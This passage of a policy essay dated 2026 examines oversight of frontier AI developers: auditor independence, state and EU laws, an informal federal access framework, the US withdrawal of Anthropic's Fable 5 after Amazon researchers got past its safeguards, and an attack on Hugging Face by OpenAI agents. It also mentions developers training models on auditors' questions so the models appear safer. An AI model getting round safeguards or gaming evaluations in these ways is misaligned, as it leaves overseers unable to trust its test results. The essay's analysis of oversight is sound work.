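Under the Accord, each company finds its own auditor, which Brundage and colleagues had already warned against. They wanted auditors' fees not to depend on the result, but they didn't think that was enough, because an auditor may still believe that its next contract depends on a favourable report. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. The signatories are due to have hired their auditors by the same date.

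Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the commitment even if one audit was thorough and the other superficial. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start and to accept independent reviews of their work.

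Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the business, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models and could also get more work if developers took the advice.

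The critics may still be right despite these interests. An auditor that does thorough work shares the public's interest in stopping rivals from selling cheap approval, but it has less reason than the public to want low barriers to entry. A rule that only accredited firms may audit would suit Schellman but might exclude a small research group that knows more about how models misbehave.

If the government chose which auditors to approve, it could leave out some of the people most likely to find a hidden flaw. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the perceived ideology of the groups best suited to auditing has made Trump administration officials suspicious of them. Many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed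 outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

### The case for agreement

Auditing by agreement can be fast. METR's investigators arrived sixteen days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face and published four weeks later. By comparison, the House committee's report on the Boeing 737 MAX came out the year after the second crash. The committee had far more material and could publish what it chose, but an AI developer may replace its models several times during an investigation that long.

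People may also talk more freely. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and described them as forthcoming. An engineer who expected her answers to become evidence in a lawsuit would probably have consulted a lawyer first. A related reason, based on Aghion and Tirole's model, may be that a developer has less to lose by informing an adviser who can't overrule it.

An agreement can also give auditors access to records that nobody could otherwise demand. No American law yet entitles a private group to read the raw reasoning of a developer's internal models, and laws that require audits are only beginning to appear. Brundage and colleagues expect early voluntary practice to influence what later laws can realistically require. Legislators could copy a developer's right to redact from these agreements as easily as an auditor's right to see transcripts.

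The circumstances of the Hugging Face case favoured an agreement, because the victim was another company and the attack was already public when OpenAI and METR made theirs. A developer whose agents misbehaved only on its own computers would have much less reason to bring in outsiders. A few developers account for most participation in voluntary assessments, and the careful ones take on burdens that the others avoid.

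Customers could change this by being sceptical, much as Milgrom's buyers are. If banks and hospitals assumed the worst about any developer without a serious audit, developers that stayed out would lose business. But customers would need to tell a serious audit from a superficial one, so every report would have to state its level of assurance and what it left out.

### Could Gujarat's remedy work for AI?

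Random assignment, payment from a central fund and repeat readings made Gujarat's auditors more honest, but those auditors were checking hundreds of plants for pollutants that any competent engineer could measure. The Accord, by contrast, has six signatories, few people are qualified to audit them, and much of the evidence is secret.

An independent body could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer at random each year, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. With only four teams on the list, each team would have a 25 percent chance of auditing a given developer in any year and a 76 percent chance of auditing it at least once in five years. Repeated audits by the same team matter less if the developer can't influence the draw, but it could still offer the auditors jobs or access for their other research.

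Conflicts of interest would shorten the list. Many AI experts own shares in developers, and Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit. If two of the four teams had such a conflict, only two would remain in the draw. One solution is to draw only the lead auditor at random, let it hire specialists for narrow questions, and publicly disclose any shares those specialists own.

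A developer also has good reason not to show confidential information to auditors it doesn't know. The body could vet every team on the list in advance, but a team that audited two rivals might carry information from one to the other. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. A large accounting firm has enough staff to keep such teams separate, but a twenty-person research group may not.

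Cost is a minor obstacle, since Level 2 audits of six developers would cost about $6 million a year at the lowest estimate. Pooling the payments would also help protect auditors' independence. A rule of thumb from other kinds of auditing is that a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees may threaten its independence. An auditor that worked only for six developers, and equally for each, would get almost 17 percent of its fees from each one. If a fund paid instead, no developer would be the auditor's client.

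A voluntary fund would still depend on the same six companies, and any of them could leave, which would cut the budget by a sixth. Having the companies pay several years in advance would reduce this risk.

The bigger problem is that auditors need more from developers than fees. METR refused payment from OpenAI but still depended on it for access, data and $400,000 worth of computing, about as much as a level 1 audit might cost. A fund could pay for the computing, but it couldn't make developers grant access. Pooled payment would therefore need a standard contract that guaranteed the same access to whichever auditor the fund appointed. That contract could draw on the baseline terms recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, a body set up to improve outside evaluation, and on the excerpts OpenAI has published from its own testing agreements.

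A second team could repeat a test on an AI model very closely if the developer had kept the same version and settings. Outsiders can no longer do this in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI has locked the main model away. OpenAI may have had sound security reasons, but a contract could require a developer to keep a model in secure storage until the checks are finished.

The second team should repeat every test that a release depends on and sample the rest. In Gujarat, checking a random fifth of the results was likely to catch an auditor who falsified many pollution readings eventually. But if the safety of an AI model depends on one test and the auditor misreports it, a random fifth has only a 20 percent chance of including that test. Gujarat also based bonuses on how auditors ranked for accuracy. A ranking would mean little with four teams, so a fixed standard of accuracy would be better.

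Repeating a test can also make it less reliable, because a developer that saw the questions the first time could train its model on them and make it look safer in the second round. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep an auditor's questions or train on them. They also suggest adding marked items to the questions, which could later reveal whether a model had been trained on them. Sealed computing environments would protect the auditor's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the auditor, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have so far tried these only on small systems outside commercial use.

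None of the three measures helps when a developer refuses to hand something over. Brundage and colleagues recommend a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. An outside body would settle disputes over what counts as a good reason. The signatories could put this rule into the contracts they are due to sign by December 31, along with the auditor's right to publish a list of what the developer refused to show.

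## Government oversight of AI developers, by statute and by informal pressure

A developer can refuse an auditor whose terms it dislikes, and nothing in the White House Accord would stop it, but it can't opt out of a law. California and the European Union already have laws on the most capable AI models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The US government also took control of some releases in 2026 without any law written for the purpose.

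### What the laws require

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models of all sizes, with stricter rules for those it presumes to carry "systemic risk" because their training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computation could fall below the computing thresholds, although the European Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk on other grounds.

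| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act, strictest tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main disclosures | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, and confidential summaries of the risks of internal use | A public safety framework | Technical documents on request and a public summary of the training data |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
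| Who can demand more | The Attorney General, by investigating or suing | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test the model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York has already opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. In Gujarat, compulsory yearly audits didn't prevent false pollution readings while polluters chose and paid the auditors. The Illinois audits could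 fail in the same way unless someone other than the developer picks the auditor or rechecks its work.

None of these laws requires developers to get permission before they release a model. To penalize a developer for breaking SB 53, California has to prove the violation in court. This is easier than proving that a model is dangerous, because the state can compare what the developer did with what its published framework promised. But if the framework promises little, the state has few commitments to enforce. Developers can also redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

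SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer when an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is close to what Demougin and Fluet recommend, since the developer has the personnel records. The rule may also narrow the information gap more than the published reports do, because an engineer can tell the state about a failed test that no official knew to ask about.

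The European Commission has much stronger powers. A developer whose model passes the threshold can avoid the stricter duties only by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to require access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. It can fine a developer that refuses or gives misleading answers, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. METR needed OpenAI's consent for everything it saw of the Hugging Face attack, whereas the Commission could require access without consent. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, compared with a limit of $1 million per violation in California. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

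The state laws could also be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump told the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' AI legislation, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025).

### Who would do the checking

A right to inspect source code is of little use without people who understand the code. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aircraft certification and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm was severe, the risks were uncertain and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to an AI model's internal workings, and leave more routine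 checks to private auditors under public supervision.

By their own rough estimate, a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this, though their comparison recorded who carried out the audits and did not measure how well the audits worked. Few overseers have close to that many staff. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office had a little over 125 staff, only some of whom work on the safety of the most capable models. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which deals mainly with fires, floods and earthquakes.

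The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main body for testing AI models. It has testing agreements with developers but no authority to restrict a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, CAISI has neither formal authority nor the resources for much real authority.

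### A framework that nobody outside can read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

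The order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement, and it gives no one an enforceable right against the government. Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

This informality has some advantages. Thirty days is about four times as long as METR had with GPT-4.5, and the agency's staff know a great deal about hacking. A review before release could catch a weakness that an incident report would reveal only after someone had exploited it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that important developers might decline to take part and that the order provided no new money.

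Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to the text, and whether participating developers could share models with other governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer outside the framework may not know what joining would commit it to, and the public can't tell whether the government has tested a given model or what it found.

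### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

By then, the government had already used a much more coercive method. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

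Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had told officials that its own researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides gave different accounts of how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the flaw as grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response for the export control order.

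Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as a narrow one that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

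These were Anthropic's own tests, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* agreed that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. However, Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too risky for general release, and Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. An official who learned that someone had found a way past the safeguards could reasonably worry about what else would get through. It is unclear whether that worry justified an immediate worldwide shutdown.

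The information gap here didn't protect the better-informed side. Anthropic knew more about its model than the Commerce Department did, but the department could impose an enormous cost before anyone had settled the facts. The protections available were thin:

| Protection | What Anthropic had | What the public had |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reportedly as little as 90 minutes to comply | None |
| Reasons | A stated risk that foreign military intelligence could use the models, without details | No published order or explanation |
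| Evidence | Only verbal evidence from officials at first | Anthropic's account and press reports |
| Right of challenge | A licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit | A lawsuit |
| Time limit | None | None |

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, the approval protected the company for three days. Hawaii's public housing tenants lost their unwritten second chances in much the same way. With a written approval under published rules, Anthropic would at least have had something it could hold officials to in court, as MetLife had.

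The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce has often sent such letters privately to stop particular sales of chips to China, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* noted that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replied that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The essay considered it a stretch to call answering a user's question a release of technology, because the user never receives the model itself.

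### How the order affected other developers

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In the meantime, the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access, staff to work beside them and computing for their research. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

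The discussions gave officials more information and better access to future models. Supporters of informal oversight could fairly point out that this took eighteen days, while Congress had yet to pass a law. But officials negotiated the terms privately with one company, and other developers could only guess what officials would expect of them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, after the government requested the limit but without a formal order. It had to wait for a broad launch until the administration agreed in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only once a company has seen what happened to Anthropic. Galanter's account of repeat players supports this. The government deals with every developer, so one damaging order makes the threat behind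 its later requests more credible, and it may never have to defend those requests in court.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. Its main concern is favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, officials secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's release while letting a competitor's go ahead. Outsiders would have trouble finding out if either happened under an unpublished framework.

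Developers have their own reasons to want rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for regulation like the Biden administration's. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, made a similar point on LinkedIn, according to CyberScoop. He said Biden's proposals were flawed and too complex, but a company could at least predict what the proposals would require.

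### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is accurate, the June order would almost certainly have failed that test.

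Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, assume it persuades the court to block 5 dangerous models and 1 safe one. If developers must instead prove that their models are safe, assume they fail to do so for 16 dangerous models and 10 safe ones.

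| | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Government must prove danger | 15 | 1 |
| Developer must prove safety | 4 | 10 |
| Government must prove danger and has much better access | 5 | 1 |

In the last row, the government can prove the danger of 15 of the 20 models because it has seen the developers' test results. It then does almost as well as under the second rule while blocking far fewer safe models. Requiring the government to prove danger is therefore most harmful when the government knows little, so the safety of Anthropic's proposal depends heavily on what it would let officials see beforehand.

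The word "imminent" makes the government's task even harder. A model that could help someone design a weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone tries to use it that way, and it isn't obvious when the risk becomes imminent. By comparison, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks once its own tests give rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Waiting is less risky when a developer runs a model on its own computers and can switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, the government can't recall them even if it later wins in court.

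The events of June are Anthropic's best argument for its bill. If officials can withdraw a company's product overnight without showing their evidence to anyone neutral, the company has no protection against a mistake or a grudge. Anthropic has also consistently supported some power to block models. Shortly before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to stop a model that a third-party assessment had found to present "unacceptable risks", with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But that sounds like a considerably lower bar than imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from a high bar.

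Some proposals fall between the June order and Anthropic's bill. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours, and would let emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The June shutdown lasted nineteen days, so the time limit would not have shortened it, though requiring a written finding might have prevented it. Requiring ongoing harm also means officials would have to wait until someone had been hurt. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. An official could act quickly on a credible warning but would soon have to defend the decision.

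The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a ban, which fits Aghion and Tirole's model. The Council therefore wants review criteria that do not depend on information companies volunteer.

### What lawsuits have brought into the open

Litigation could have answered some of the questions that the June order left open. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Legion dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether using a model remotely counts as an export, so the government can try the same method again. The government may have lifted the controls for reasons other than avoiding an unfavourable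 ruling, but the effect was much the same as when Galanter's car manufacturers settled their weak cases.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has gone much further. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

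- In August, a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

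The cases took about half a year to get this far. They made the government state a reason that others could examine, and one court looked past that reason to the government's motive. An informal negotiation would hardly have allowed either. But the judges were deciding what the Pentagon could do to a supplier, so they barely addressed whether Claude is safe or what limits the military should accept. The lawsuits also protected Anthropic, a company with exceptional means that investors had valued at more than $900 billion. A small developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms because it couldn't afford to lose the business or pay for two lawsuits.

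In California's case against OpenAI, the government is the party that lacks information. The state sued on November 16, 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case is less than three weeks old, so its allegations have not yet been tested.

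A lawsuit by California could eventually cover much of what METR's agreement with OpenAI left out. American civil procedure lets a party demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise an opponent who refuses. California could ask how the behaviour arose in training, what happened before June 26 and what safeguards OpenAI had considered. It might also ask the court to let its experts test the research model that OpenAI has locked away.

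The state also knows roughly where to look, because METR and OpenAI have published accounts of the attack. In Block and colleagues' experiment, adversarial procedure did better than judge-led procedure when the less informed party had a clue like this. The voluntary investigation may therefore make the lawsuit more effective. It may also make the next voluntary investigation harder to arrange if developers conclude that what they tell an outside investigator will help someone sue them.

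California still has to prove its case. Its lawyers will need technical experts to make sense of the records, and OpenAI can afford as many experts as it likes. The company may release several new models before a trial. A judge can also keep commercially sensitive evidence under seal, and if the two sides settle, the public may never see most of what the state found.
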